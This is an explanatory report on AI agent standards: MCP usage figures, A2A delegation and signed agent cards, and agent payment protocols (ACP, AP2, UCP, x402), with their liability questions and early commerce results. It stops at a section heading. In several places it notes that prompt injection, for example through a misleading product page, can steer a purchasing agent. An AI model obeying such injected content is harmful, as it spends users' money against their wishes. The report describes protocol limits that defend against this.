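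By then, Anthropic's main competitors relied on a standard that Anthropic owned. That same day, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. All eight companies took founding platinum membership, which costs $350,000 according to Willison (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation*.

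The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started with two projects besides MCP: goose, an open-source agent contributed by Block, and AGENTS.md, a format contributed by OpenAI for giving coding agents instructions about a project. Transferring MCP to the foundation made it safer for competitors to build on, since Anthropic alone could no longer decide its future. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), reported in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that more than 2,500 people had contributed to the standard by its second anniversary in November 2026.

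### What the usage figures measure

The most prominent figure is how often computers download MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code for building applications and servers. Monthly downloads rose from 97 million in December 2025 to nearly half a billion in July 2026. Faisal reports that Anthropic put the figure at more than 700 million that November.

These totals are far larger than the number of people or companies using MCP. Many companies test their software automatically whenever someone changes it, and each test may download the kit again. A team that runs fifty tests a day could account for 1,500 downloads a month even if its software has no users. Other software may include the kit as a component, so some developers download it without using MCP. But one downloaded copy can also run a server that answers millions of calls. Downloads are therefore better evidence that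 developers are building with MCP than of how much agents use it.

*Connecting Context* (Smith, 2026), a set of slides from February 2026, reported that only 1.77% of the connections that applications opened to Hugging Face's server led to a tool call. Tool calls made up around 1% of the traffic. Some applications probably connect to every server on their list when they start, whether or not the user needs it. The data cover only one company's server, and they predate the July revision, which removed the opening messages that Smith was counting.

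Tool calls are a closer measure of real use. In August 2026, ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). On average, calls nearly doubled every month. The foundation gave no absolute number, so the January level may have been low. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find during this period, and one user request can produce several calls.

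Other companies also reported growth. Calls to the email service Resend doubled between July and August and passed a million a month. Railway, which hosts software, had more than six times as many daily MCP users in August as in July. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls at the database company Neon grew by about 14% a week from August, or roughly 75% a month. Google's open-source tools for connecting agents to databases handled over 20 million calls in a month earlier in 2026, or about eight a second, which is one of the larger absolute figures. All these figures come from organisations with an interest in MCP's success, and companies whose usage stayed flat had little reason to publish theirs.

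More calls do not always mean more useful work, either. Smith called the raw number a potentially misleading "vanity metric", because an agent that keeps failing may also keep making calls. Kearns gives an example from GitHub, where an agent only had to scan changes to local files. In a single run, it called a tool for searching code repositories 342 times, 58% of all its tool calls, although the job did not require that tool.

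Honeycomb, whose software lets engineers query data about how their systems are running, has published a more informative figure. Its director of AI strategy said in July 2026 that agents make nearly 20% of all interactive queries each month, and credited the adoption of MCP. Unlike a count of calls, this figure compares agents with people doing the same kind of task. It does not measure how much human work the agents replaced, because their share would also be 20% if they added 20 queries to the 80 people were already making. Honeycomb's customers are also mostly software engineers, who tend to adopt such tools early. Some of these agents might have reached the data through an ordinary API if MCP had not existed.

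In December 2025 Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers. A year later, the best outside count, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, found 78,140 listed servers, nearly all from the official registry, though a listing does not show that anyone uses the server. It could measure installations for 24,806 of them, which totaled about 99 million over 30 days. These are also package downloads, so they have the same weakness as the figures for development kits, and they miss remote servers, which need no installation.

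Ten servers accounted for about 65% of the measured installations, and the top 200 for 85%. The other 24,600 or so averaged about 600 installations a month each, some of which would have been automated. A fault in one of the top ten could therefore affect far more users than a fault in almost any other server.

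## How do agents from different companies find and instruct each other?

MCP suits software with a defined function, such as looking up a forecast. But an airline's agent that rearranges a cancelled trip may take an hour, need to ask the passenger questions, or decline the job. Agent2Agent (A2A) gives separately built agents common rules for handing over this kind of work.

### From agent card to result

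*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file that describes what an agent can do, where to send it requests and how to sign in. A task is one piece of work, with an ID and a current state. A message carries text, files or data between agents. An artifact is what a task produces, such as a document or a driving route.

Cheng reports in *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* that Tencent has been connecting its messaging app, WeChat, to the assistants built into phones from Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo. Users can ask the assistant to start a WeChat call or send a message. The Agentic AI Foundation counts this integration among A2A's deployments.

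Suppose someone asks Celia, Huawei's assistant, to video-call Chen on WeChat. Tencent's version may differ in detail, but under A2A's rules the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. Tencent publishes an agent card for WeChat's agent, normally at a fixed address on its website. The card lists starting calls as one of the agent's skills.
2. Celia reads the card and picks the first connection method on it that Celia also supports.
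3. Celia signs in and sends a message asking for a video call with Chen.
4. WeChat's agent opens a task and returns its ID. For a very simple request, it could answer directly without opening one.
5. The user has two contacts called Chen, so WeChat's agent marks the task "input required" and asks which one. Celia puts the question to the user and sends back the answer with the same ID.
6. WeChat's agent starts the call and marks the task "completed".

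The state tells the requesting agent what it can do next:

| State of the task | What it means | What the requesting agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The other agent has the job | Wait, check progress or ask to cancel |
| Input required | The other agent needs more information | Send it with the same task ID |
| Authorisation required | The job needs a credential or someone's approval | Supply it, negotiate, refuse or pass the request on |
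| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The task is over | Open a new task if there is more to do |

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent can ask another to cancel a job it has delegated. The receiving agent attempts to stop, but the job may already have finished or reached a stage where it cannot be canceled. A user who changes their mind therefore depends on the other company's software to stop the job.

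By default, the requesting agent waits until the task ends or needs something. For longer jobs, it can check back periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the other agent a web address to send notifications to.

### What the other agent keeps private

The specification calls its approach "opaque execution". Celia sees the card, the state of the task and whatever WeChat's agent sends back, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or plans. WeChat's agent might call several MCP servers or delegate part of the task to a third company's agent, and A2A does not require it to tell Celia.

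MCP servers and A2A agents both hide their code from the caller. An MCP tool call has set inputs, but an agent that delegates through A2A can describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the other agent to work out the steps. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents.

In practice, MCP and A2A overlap. MCP servers can now ask users questions and handle long jobs too. A company can also put an agent behind what looks like an ordinary MCP tool, so some work that passes between agents never appears as A2A traffic.

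A task can be delegated along a chain of agents from several companies. If the third agent needs approval for a payment, it can pause its task and ask the second, which can pause its own task and ask the first, until the request reaches a person. Ghumare's second instalment of *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that credentials should take a separate route, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them. Approval for one step must not count as approval for later ones. These rules address a real danger, but each company decides whether to follow them. Ghumare adds that developers complain that a request is hard to trace across layers, because each layer keeps its own records.

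### What a signature on a card proves

An impostor could copy WeChat's card and change only the address to redirect requests. A2A uses signed agent cards to detect such changes. The publisher's software converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from them. The reader's software converts the card the same way and checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the content since the publisher signed it. Version 0.3 of A2A had a place for signatures, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them.

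The check proves that the holder of a key signed this card, but not that the holder is honest or competent, since a fraudulent company can sign its own card. Ghumare stresses that the reader has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Signing is also optional, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, so a missing signature may mean only that the publisher did not bother to sign.

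A2A also doesn't define what a skill means. An agent's card describes each skill with a name, tags and examples, but two companies can use the same words for services of very different quality. Developers have to use a model or their own rules to choose the agent that fits the job.

An agent that already knows which company it wants can find that company's card at the fixed address. But an agent looking for any plumber in Leeds needs a directory, and A2A has no standard one. *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published Agentic Resource Discovery, a draft specification for how agents find and verify tools online. If directories become the usual way to find agents, their operators will have a good deal of influence over which agents get work.

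### From Google's project to version 1.0

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. Google named Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as its partners in the new project.

IBM had a competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A that August, within five months of A2A's launch. According to Tyk's *Agent protocols*, A2A adopted the IBM protocol's ideas for long-running work, and developers using IBM's platform received adapters and a migration guide. The old documents remain online for reference.

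Version 1.0 of A2A followed on 12 March 2026. It changed the format of cards and messages enough to break software written for version 0.3, though an agent can offer both versions at once. The official JavaScript development kit did not reach 1.0 until 22 July. On 17 August, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

### What "more than 150 organisations" counts

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gives the best-known adoption figure, which is that more than 150 organisations support the standard, up from more than 50 at the launch. A supporter might run thousands of A2A tasks a day or might only have endorsed the standard. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100 technology companies. The two statements are compatible, but they suggest that nobody is counting very carefully.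 The figure was still "over 150" in August.

The Linux Foundation also reported that more than 22,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, but this is weak evidence of adoption because starring takes one click. It gave stronger evidence in reporting that Microsoft and Amazon had built A2A into their platforms for developing agents, so many businesses can now use it without much extra work. The announcement also describes live use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but gives no figures for the amount of use.

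The closest available measure of reach comes from phones. Honor was the first brand to support the WeChat feature, and a source told Caixin Global (2026) that half of Honor's active devices could already use it in June 2026. *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages* (Li, 2026) puts WeChat's user base at 1.4 billion. Neither figure measures how often people use the feature. Huawei has gone further in one respect by making A2A the standard link between Celia and the agents inside apps on its operating system, HarmonyOS. Celia can give an app's agent a long task, have it operate the app's screens or ask it for recommendations.

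The evidence for MCP is flawed, but it includes counts of actual tool calls. Neither foundation's announcement about A2A gives a number of tasks, messages or active agents. Some A2A traffic probably runs between agents within one company, which would be weak evidence of whether agents from different companies can work together.

WeChat's arrangement is also between companies that already know each other. Tencent chose a controlled connection with particular phone makers over assistants that read the screen, and it offers them only calls and messages. An assistant can do less through the standard than by operating the screen, but it can do it more reliably, and Tencent decides which actions to allow. Cheng reports that the feature relies on "dual authorization", which presumably means that both the assistant and WeChat need permission.

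Huawei engineers have found the A2A and MCP standards awkward on phones. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration Context and AuthZ*, a short talk to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Li and Shao argued that the two standards make agents resend too much text to keep each other informed. They also criticised asking the user for consent at every step. Phones have limited battery power, and people want answers quickly. But a user who consents once to a whole chain of actions has fewer chances to stop it.

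All this shows that A2A is widely available and in real use, but not that agents from many companies routinely find and hire one another, which the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues would require.

### Rival standards in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a startup led by Bret Taylor, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies developing it. The first draft appeared three days after the announcement.

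poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) describes how a person's agent deals with a business. The agent first reads a file on the company's website to see how to connect. It can then ask simple questions as a guest, such as whether an item is in stock. If the job requires the customer's account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent may only read information or also make changes. The draft does not yet allow finer limits, such as letting the agent change a delivery date but not cancel the order.

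Under Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol, a company decides whether a personal agent goes through its website, its API or its own agent. The protocol therefore doesn't require the company to have an agent, though it overlaps with A2A on finding a company and signing in. Its competitors include Decagon's PACT. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Shopify and Stripe already support a rival protocol run by Visa. Large companies can easily back several standards, which is another reason not to read much into lists of supporters.

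Taylor also chairs OpenAI, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined at launch, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting. A standard for personal agents will be much less useful to shops if two of the main makers of assistants stay out. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026), who advises businesses on technology, expects most customers to accept the default permissions, so whoever sets the defaults effectively sets the rules. Neely adds that a protocol that settles who gets in may still leave open who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

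In late November, PYMNTS wrote in *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) that rival AI companies were "reportedly" working together on protocols for agents. This second-hand account is at most evidence of talks, and gives no reason to expect a particular standard. Firmer evidence of cooperation came in October, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba handed agent projects to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the French technology site Goodtech (2026).

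### Who sets the rules and what they can require

A technical steering committee decides what goes into A2A. The unofficial A2A Protocol Guide lists its members as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Those are the founding companies plus IBM, and most of them sell software or cloud services to businesses. Huawei and Tencent are not on the list, although their deployment on phones and in messaging is among the largest known. Neither are OpenAI and Anthropic, though both co-founded the body that now hosts the standard.

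The committee can change the specification, retire old features and decide what an agent must do to comply. Its security requirements include rejecting requests without valid credentials. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that an agent must also check on every operation whether the caller has a right to the task. A caller that asks for a list of tasks should see only its own.

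Nobody has to adopt A2A, and the committee has no power to inspect the companies that do. The project offers tools that test whether an agent's messages follow the rules. These tools can catch a malformed card or a reply in the wrong order, but they can't show what a company does with the data it receives, or whether a person really approved a step that its agent reports as approved. A2A deliberately leaves that part of the system private.

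## How can an agent be authorised to spend money?

Banks and card networks built their checks for online shopping on the assumption that a person sees the price, enters their card details and clicks a button. If an agent places the order, the shop can't tell whether the customer wanted this item at this price, and the bank can't tell whether an unusual charge is a theft, an agent's mistake or a routine purchase. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, existing payment systems also can't settle who is accountable if the purchase is wrong.

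Without a payment standard, an agent that operates a browser can fill in a checkout form with a saved card. Little then restricts its spending besides the card's limit and the bank's fraud checks. For ordinary shopping, payment standards mostly add tighter limits and evidence that the agent had permission to spend.

### A token for one purchase

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, uses the existing card system but restricts what anyone can do with the card. A customer saves a card in ChatGPT. At checkout, OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits directly to the company that processes the shop's card payments. That company returns a token, a code that stands in for the card. OpenAI sends the token to the shop with the order, and the shop uses it to take the payment.

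In an example from the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a payment token has a $100 maximum and an expiry time. It works for only one checkout session with one seller, so a thief could not use it at another shop. The standard currently allows only one-time tokens, so an agent can't reuse one for next month's order.

The request for a token must include a fraud score but not a signature from the customer, so the processor relies on the AI company to have obtained the customer's agreement. The Agentic Commerce Protocol still lets the shop accept or decline an order based on the agent or the individual transaction. Stripe was the first processor to support these tokens, and Checkout.com now offers its own version, described in *Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

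Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* keeps the shop, not OpenAI, as the seller. The shop remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the shop.

### Mandates signed by the user

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires stronger evidence in the form of a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. The first version, from September 2025, had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, reorganised them into two.

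The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, and to the payment processor. Either mandate can be "closed", applying to one exact order, or "open", setting limits for an order the agent has not found yet.

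When the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app.
3. The screen shows the user the order. The user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
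4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the current cart.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order and takes the money. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

The payment mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing the price by a cent would produce a different one. If an agent shows the user one order and pays for another, it will therefore fail a check.

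AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection. The trusted surface must not use a language model to communicate, and every check has to run in ordinary code, even at a shop that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

### Purchases without the user

For some errands, such as buying concert tickets when they go on sale at three in the morning, an agent is only useful if it can finish them alone. The first version of AP2 described such purchases but left full support for later, and version 0.2 added it.

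Before leaving, the user approves open mandates that contain the limits and name a cryptographic key belonging to the agent. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates with that key and presents both sets. The shop and the payment companies then check whether the order falls within the limits.

In the documentation's example, a user wants a limited-edition gold sneaker in a women's size 9. The open mandates allow one pair, from one named shop, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. The agent finds the pair at that shop for $199, so the purchase can go ahead. At $201 it would fail, even if the agent were confident that the user would have paid the extra dollar.

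Other limits cover repeat purchases. Suppose a user allows one order a month for a year, with a maximum of $100 per order and a total budget of $1,000. If every order cost $100, the agent would have to stop after the tenth, when the budget ran out. To enforce the budget, someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate.

The price limit is in the payment mandate, so a shop doesn't need to know that the user would have paid $200. This improves on the first version, in which the shop received the user's intent mandate and could see a budget written into it. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit.

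Some of a user's wishes don't translate into limits that code can check. In an example from the first version, a user asks for two tickets to a show in Las Vegas for no more than $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Version 0.2 can restrict an order to certain sellers and a list of acceptable items, but none of the limits it defines covers distance from the stage. Developers can add new types of limit, but any company that doesn't recognise one has to reject the purchase.

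A seller can also bring the user back into the decision. In the concert example, the seller has three kinds of seat that fit the request and asks the user to choose one. It could instead have sold the agent the cheapest tickets that qualified. The seller therefore helps decide how independently the agent acts, and it wants both to make the sale and to avoid a return.

### A $35 bouquet from profile to order

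ACP's payment token and AP2's mandates cover the payment itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) also covers the rest of the purchase. Handa and Gupta demonstrate it with a fictional flower shop. Their demonstration ends after the shop applies a discount, so the last three steps below follow UCP's published rules for completing a purchase.

1. **The shop publishes a profile.** This file, at a fixed address on its website, lists checkout, discounts and delivery as supported features, and Google Pay and Shop Pay among the ways to pay.
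2. **The agent opens a checkout.** It asks for one item with the code "bouquet_roses" and supplies the buyer's name and email address.
3. **The shop sets the price.** It returns a checkout number and a total of 3500, which means $35.00 because UCP counts in cents.
4. **The agent enters the discount code 10OFF.** The shop takes off 10%, or 350 cents, and returns a new total of 3150.
5. **The user approves the order.** The agent's application shows the $31.50 total and the user confirms it.
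6. **The application completes the checkout.** It sends the shop the chosen payment method and a payment token, and the shop's processor takes $31.50.
7. **The shop creates an order.** The order record links back to the checkout and shows one bouquet ordered and none delivered yet.

The shop controls the price throughout. In step 2 the agent called the item "Red Rose", but the shop used the item code and replied with its own title, "Bouquet of Red Roses", and its own price. An agent that misread the price could mislead the user, but it could not make the shop charge the wrong amount.

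The demonstration is also simpler than a real purchase because the agent never supplies a delivery address and the shop charges nothing for delivery. A real florist would need the address and might add a delivery fee to the total. Shopify tells developers that a checkout stays "incomplete" while information is missing, and that the shop can mark it "requires escalation" to send the buyer to its own website to finish.

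Before any of this, the shop and the agent's application have to agree on which features to use. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the shop compares its list of features with the application's and picks the newest version of each feature that both support. If only one side supports discounts, the purchase can go ahead without them.

Step 5 normally requires a person. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the user must finalise the purchase by hand on a trusted screen unless both sides support AP2 mandates. Once both sides agree to use mandates, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* forbids them from returning to an unprotected checkout. The shop must then sign its terms and reject any order that arrives without a mandate.

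Suppose the user had signed an open mandate for the bouquet with a limit of $40 and then boarded a plane. The agent could pay $31.50 without asking. If the florist added $9 for delivery, the total would be $40.50 and the payment would fail. The user would avoid an unexpected charge, but the flowers would not be sent.

### Payment per request in stablecoins

Card payments work better for a purchase like a bouquet than for a single page of data that costs a fraction of a cent. The software that sells such data may not have a checkout page either. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, published the x402 protocol for this kind of purchase in May 2025, according to Spark's *x402*. The protocol uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

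The x402 protocol takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but never gave a standard use. According to Circle, which issues a stablecoin, an agent first requests something, and the server replies with code 402, a price and an address for the money. The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and returns what the agent asked for. The agent does not need an account with the seller, and no person has to approve the payment.

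Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes two ways to set the amount an agent pays. Under "exact", the agent pays the quoted price. Under "upto", it approves a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, which suits metered services.

Both limits apply to a single payment. An agent stuck in a loop that buys the same one-cent page 100,000 times would spend $1,000, and every payment would be valid. The total an agent can spend depends on how much money the owner puts in its wallet and on any spending rules the wallet enforces. The signature proves that whoever holds the wallet's key approved the payment, but the holder may be a program that no person was watching.

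Eco points out that the money also moves on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, instead of through a card network. The buyer therefore cannot ask a bank for a chargeback and depends on the seller for a refund. This hardly matters for a one-cent page, but it matters more as the sums grow. AP2's documentation already includes a sample in which an agent uses x402 to pay while the user is away.

### The card networks' schemes

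Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that a shop can distinguish them from other automated visitors. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents special tokens in place of card numbers, which also lets the bank see that an agent was involved. Both schemes help to identify the agent, but doing so does not show what the user asked it to buy.

Mastercard and Google developed another framework, Verifiable Intent, to record what the user authorised. In April 2026 they contributed it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. PYMNTS reports that one FIDO group will draw on both contributions to write specifications for payments by agents, while another works on how users can safely delegate actions. Google no longer owns AP2, and the protocol is likely to change again as a result of this work.

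The card networks' schemes may matter more than you would expect from their technical content, because the networks write the rules for disputed card payments. A shop might accept a mandate as proof and still lose a dispute over the payment if the network gives the mandate little weight.

### The standards compared

| | ACP | AP2 | UCP | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the purchase | The customer, through the AI company's app | The user, or the agent within limits the user approved | The user on a trusted screen, or as in AP2 | Whoever controls the wallet, often the agent itself |
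| What is signed | No customer signature required | The shop's terms and the mandates | The same as AP2, if both sides use mandates | The payment |
| Who remains the seller | The shop | The shop | The shop | Whoever runs the paid service |
| What limits the sum | A maximum on a single-use token | The exact total, or the limits in an open mandate | The total the user approves, or as in AP2 | The price or maximum for each request, and the money in the wallet |
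| Can the payment be reversed? | Yes, by refund or card chargeback | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method | Only if the seller sends the money back |

The standards overlap, and some can be used together. A florist could sell through UCP, require AP2 mandates and take payment by card. In April 2026, Stripe, which created ACP with OpenAI, joined the council that governs UCP, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

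### What a mandate proves

A valid signature on a mandate, like one on an agent card, shows that the key's holder signed its terms and that nobody has altered them since. If the mandate was open, the shop and the payment companies can also confirm that the final order stayed within its limits.

How closely a signed mandate ties a purchase to the user depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to hold it. In the first case, a bank or card network issues the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs with it. In the second, the company signs on the user's behalf with a key on its own servers, so the shop has to trust that the company asked the user and that the user agreed. The company must also keep the key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could approve its own purchases.

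A mandate does not show that the agent chose well. If the agent buying the $35 bouquet forgot the discount code, it would pay $3.50 too much, but the order would still pass every check under a $40 limit. The order would also pass if a misleading product page persuaded the agent to pick wilted flowers from a list of acceptable ones. AP2's documentation acknowledges that prompt injection may cause bad purchases, and the protocol relies on the limits to cap the damage.

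The user can tighten those limits, but this makes the agent less convenient. If the mandate names one shop, one item and a maximum price, the agent can decide little except when to buy. A mandate for "anything suitable under $500" would make the agent more useful, but a mistake could cost up to $500. Presumably many people will set generous limits to avoid interruptions.

A signature also doesn't show that the user understood the order. Someone who taps "approve" without noticing that the shoes are blue has still signed for them. If a thief takes over the user's account, the mandate may look valid, so investigators would have to study how the thief signed in.

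### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

Under ACP and UCP, the shop remains the "merchant of record", the business formally responsible for the sale. A customer who pays by card for flowers that never arrive can therefore ask the florist for a refund or the bank for a chargeback, much as with any other online order. The standards settle this part of liability more clearly than any other.

Mistakes by the agent are harder to handle. The first version of AP2 listed the evidence that would bear on several kinds of dispute. If the agent picked blue shoes instead of red and the user approved the cart, the signed cart would show the blue shoes. If the agent bought them without the user's approval and against the user's instructions, comparing the mandate with the order would reveal the mismatch. If a customer approved a purchase and later called it fraud to get the money back, the shop could produce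 the customer's signature.

The list gives the evidence for each case but does not say who should bear the loss. It describes itself as a non-binding guide, since every payment network sets its own liability rules. Its general principle is that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the shop or the bank that issued the card, and on an agent only when the agent made a wrong decision that was crucial to the purchase. An agent has no money of its own, so the company behind it would presumably pay in that case.

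Version 0.2 specifies how to check mandates and receipts as evidence, but does not cover how disputes are handled. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that payments by agents risk "unclear accountability" without strong guardrails.

Existing law may not fully fill the gap. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. A signed mandate is good evidence of what the user authorised, so it could help or hurt the user's claim. The user would have a strong argument if the agent exceeded the mandate's limits, but a much weaker one if it made a foolish purchase within them.

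A general assistant might also pass a shopping task to a specialist agent from another company, a kind of delegation that A2A supports. AP2's designers think mandates could in principle pass from one shopping agent to another, but version 0.2 has no rules for this. If the specialist bought the wrong thing, the user, the two companies and the shop would have to use their own records and contracts to work out whose mistake it was.

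## How much are agents actually buying?

A person who wants the $35 bouquet can find the florist through an assistant and then pay on the florist's website. They can also approve the purchase inside the assistant, or tell an agent to buy flowers within set limits without asking again. Companies call all three "agentic commerce", although the agent decides to buy only in the third. Most of the large growth figures describe people finding products through assistants.

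### Six months of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which ran on ACP, on 29 September 2025. ChatGPT users in the United States could tap "Buy" on an Etsy seller's product and confirm the order, delivery and payment details without leaving the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), more than a million Shopify merchants would soon follow. Each purchase could contain only one item, and the seller paid OpenAI a small fee. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, and the feature could eventually take significant market share from Google's search advertising, according to Fortune (2025).

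Hardly any Shopify merchants joined. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors on 3 March 2026 that about a dozen were selling through AI tools, across ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot combined, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that a month earlier Shopify had given the research firm a number closer to 30 for ChatGPT's checkout, which would still be only 0.003% of the promised million. The later count is smaller even though it covers more assistants, so Shopify was probably not counting the same thing each time.

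The shops that did take part sold little. An Etsy spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) that the company had millions of items available but saw no large volume of sales. At Walmart, the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) for products sold inside the chat was a third of the rate for products that required a click through to its website. The two groups contained different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap.

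On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

### Why so few people bought in the chat

OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not given merchants enough flexibility. Someone familiar with the project was blunter, telling the news site The Information that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there.

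Walmart's Daniel Danker blamed the one-item limit. Customers who already had items in a Walmart cart did not want to pay for one more separately, and they feared that five purchases would arrive in five boxes. Retailers also had reason to dislike selling through someone else's chat window, because they lose the chance to show customers other products. One executive told Modern Retail that the feature would need coupons, loyalty schemes, live stock levels and store pick-up before it was ready.

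Forrester also identified stock as a problem, because assistants sometimes showed items that had sold out or that the shop had never meant to sell through them. According to The Keyword, Finkelstein attributed the slow rollout to AI infrastructure that companies were still developing. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* says OpenAI never built a way to collect state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign of low sales. The lack of one could equally have been an obstacle to adding shops.

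Some of these explanations address why few shops joined, and others why few shoppers bought. Etsy's experience suggests that a shortage of shops was not the main problem, because shoppers there had plenty to choose from. A March 2026 Forrester survey of regular AI assistant users in the United States, Britain and Canada also suggests this, as completing a purchase ranked last among the uses they reported.

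Shopify told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that its customers now find a product in ChatGPT and pay on the merchant's own store, either in a browser window inside the app or in a separate tab. Larger retailers have built apps that run within ChatGPT. Walmart's app supports loyalty accounts and Walmart's own payment system, while the Lowe's app sends people to its website to pay. After OpenAI mostly withdrew Instant Checkout, its documentation still offered the feature to approved partners, according to TechInformed.

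ACP is still in use, but its main purpose has changed. Target, Best Buy, Sephora and others now use it to supply ChatGPT with product information, so a retailer's support for ACP no longer means that an agent can pay there.

### Google's checkout and Alibaba's

Google kept expanding its checkout during 2026. Target and Walmart switched it on in Gemini and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, on the day UCP launched in January. Google brought the checkout into ordinary search results in May and added hotel bookings with ten partners in August, though Rijo notes that people still have to finish booking a flight on the airline's site. In October, Google launched a cart in the United States that holds items from several shops. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) explains that shoppers can pay inside the cart or move it to the store's own site. Canada got direct checkout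 in November, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026).

All this shows where people can buy, but not how many do. Access is also limited for shops, since American merchants can offer checkout on Google's pages only after Google selects them (Rijo, 2026, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*).

The best evidence that people will buy inside an assistant comes from China. According to a Forrester timeline, Alipay's AI payment service had handled 120 million transactions by 13 February 2026, mostly through Alibaba's assistant, Qwen, and mainly for food and drink from Alibaba's own delivery business. Alibaba later put Qwen's active users at 300 million, so this is well under one transaction per user, but it is far more than OpenAI achieved. One group of affiliated companies ran the assistant, the shop and the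 payment system, so the service relied little on open standards between companies. Nobody had to persuade an outside retailer to give up its checkout, which is probably a large part of why it worked.

### What Shopify's growth figures count

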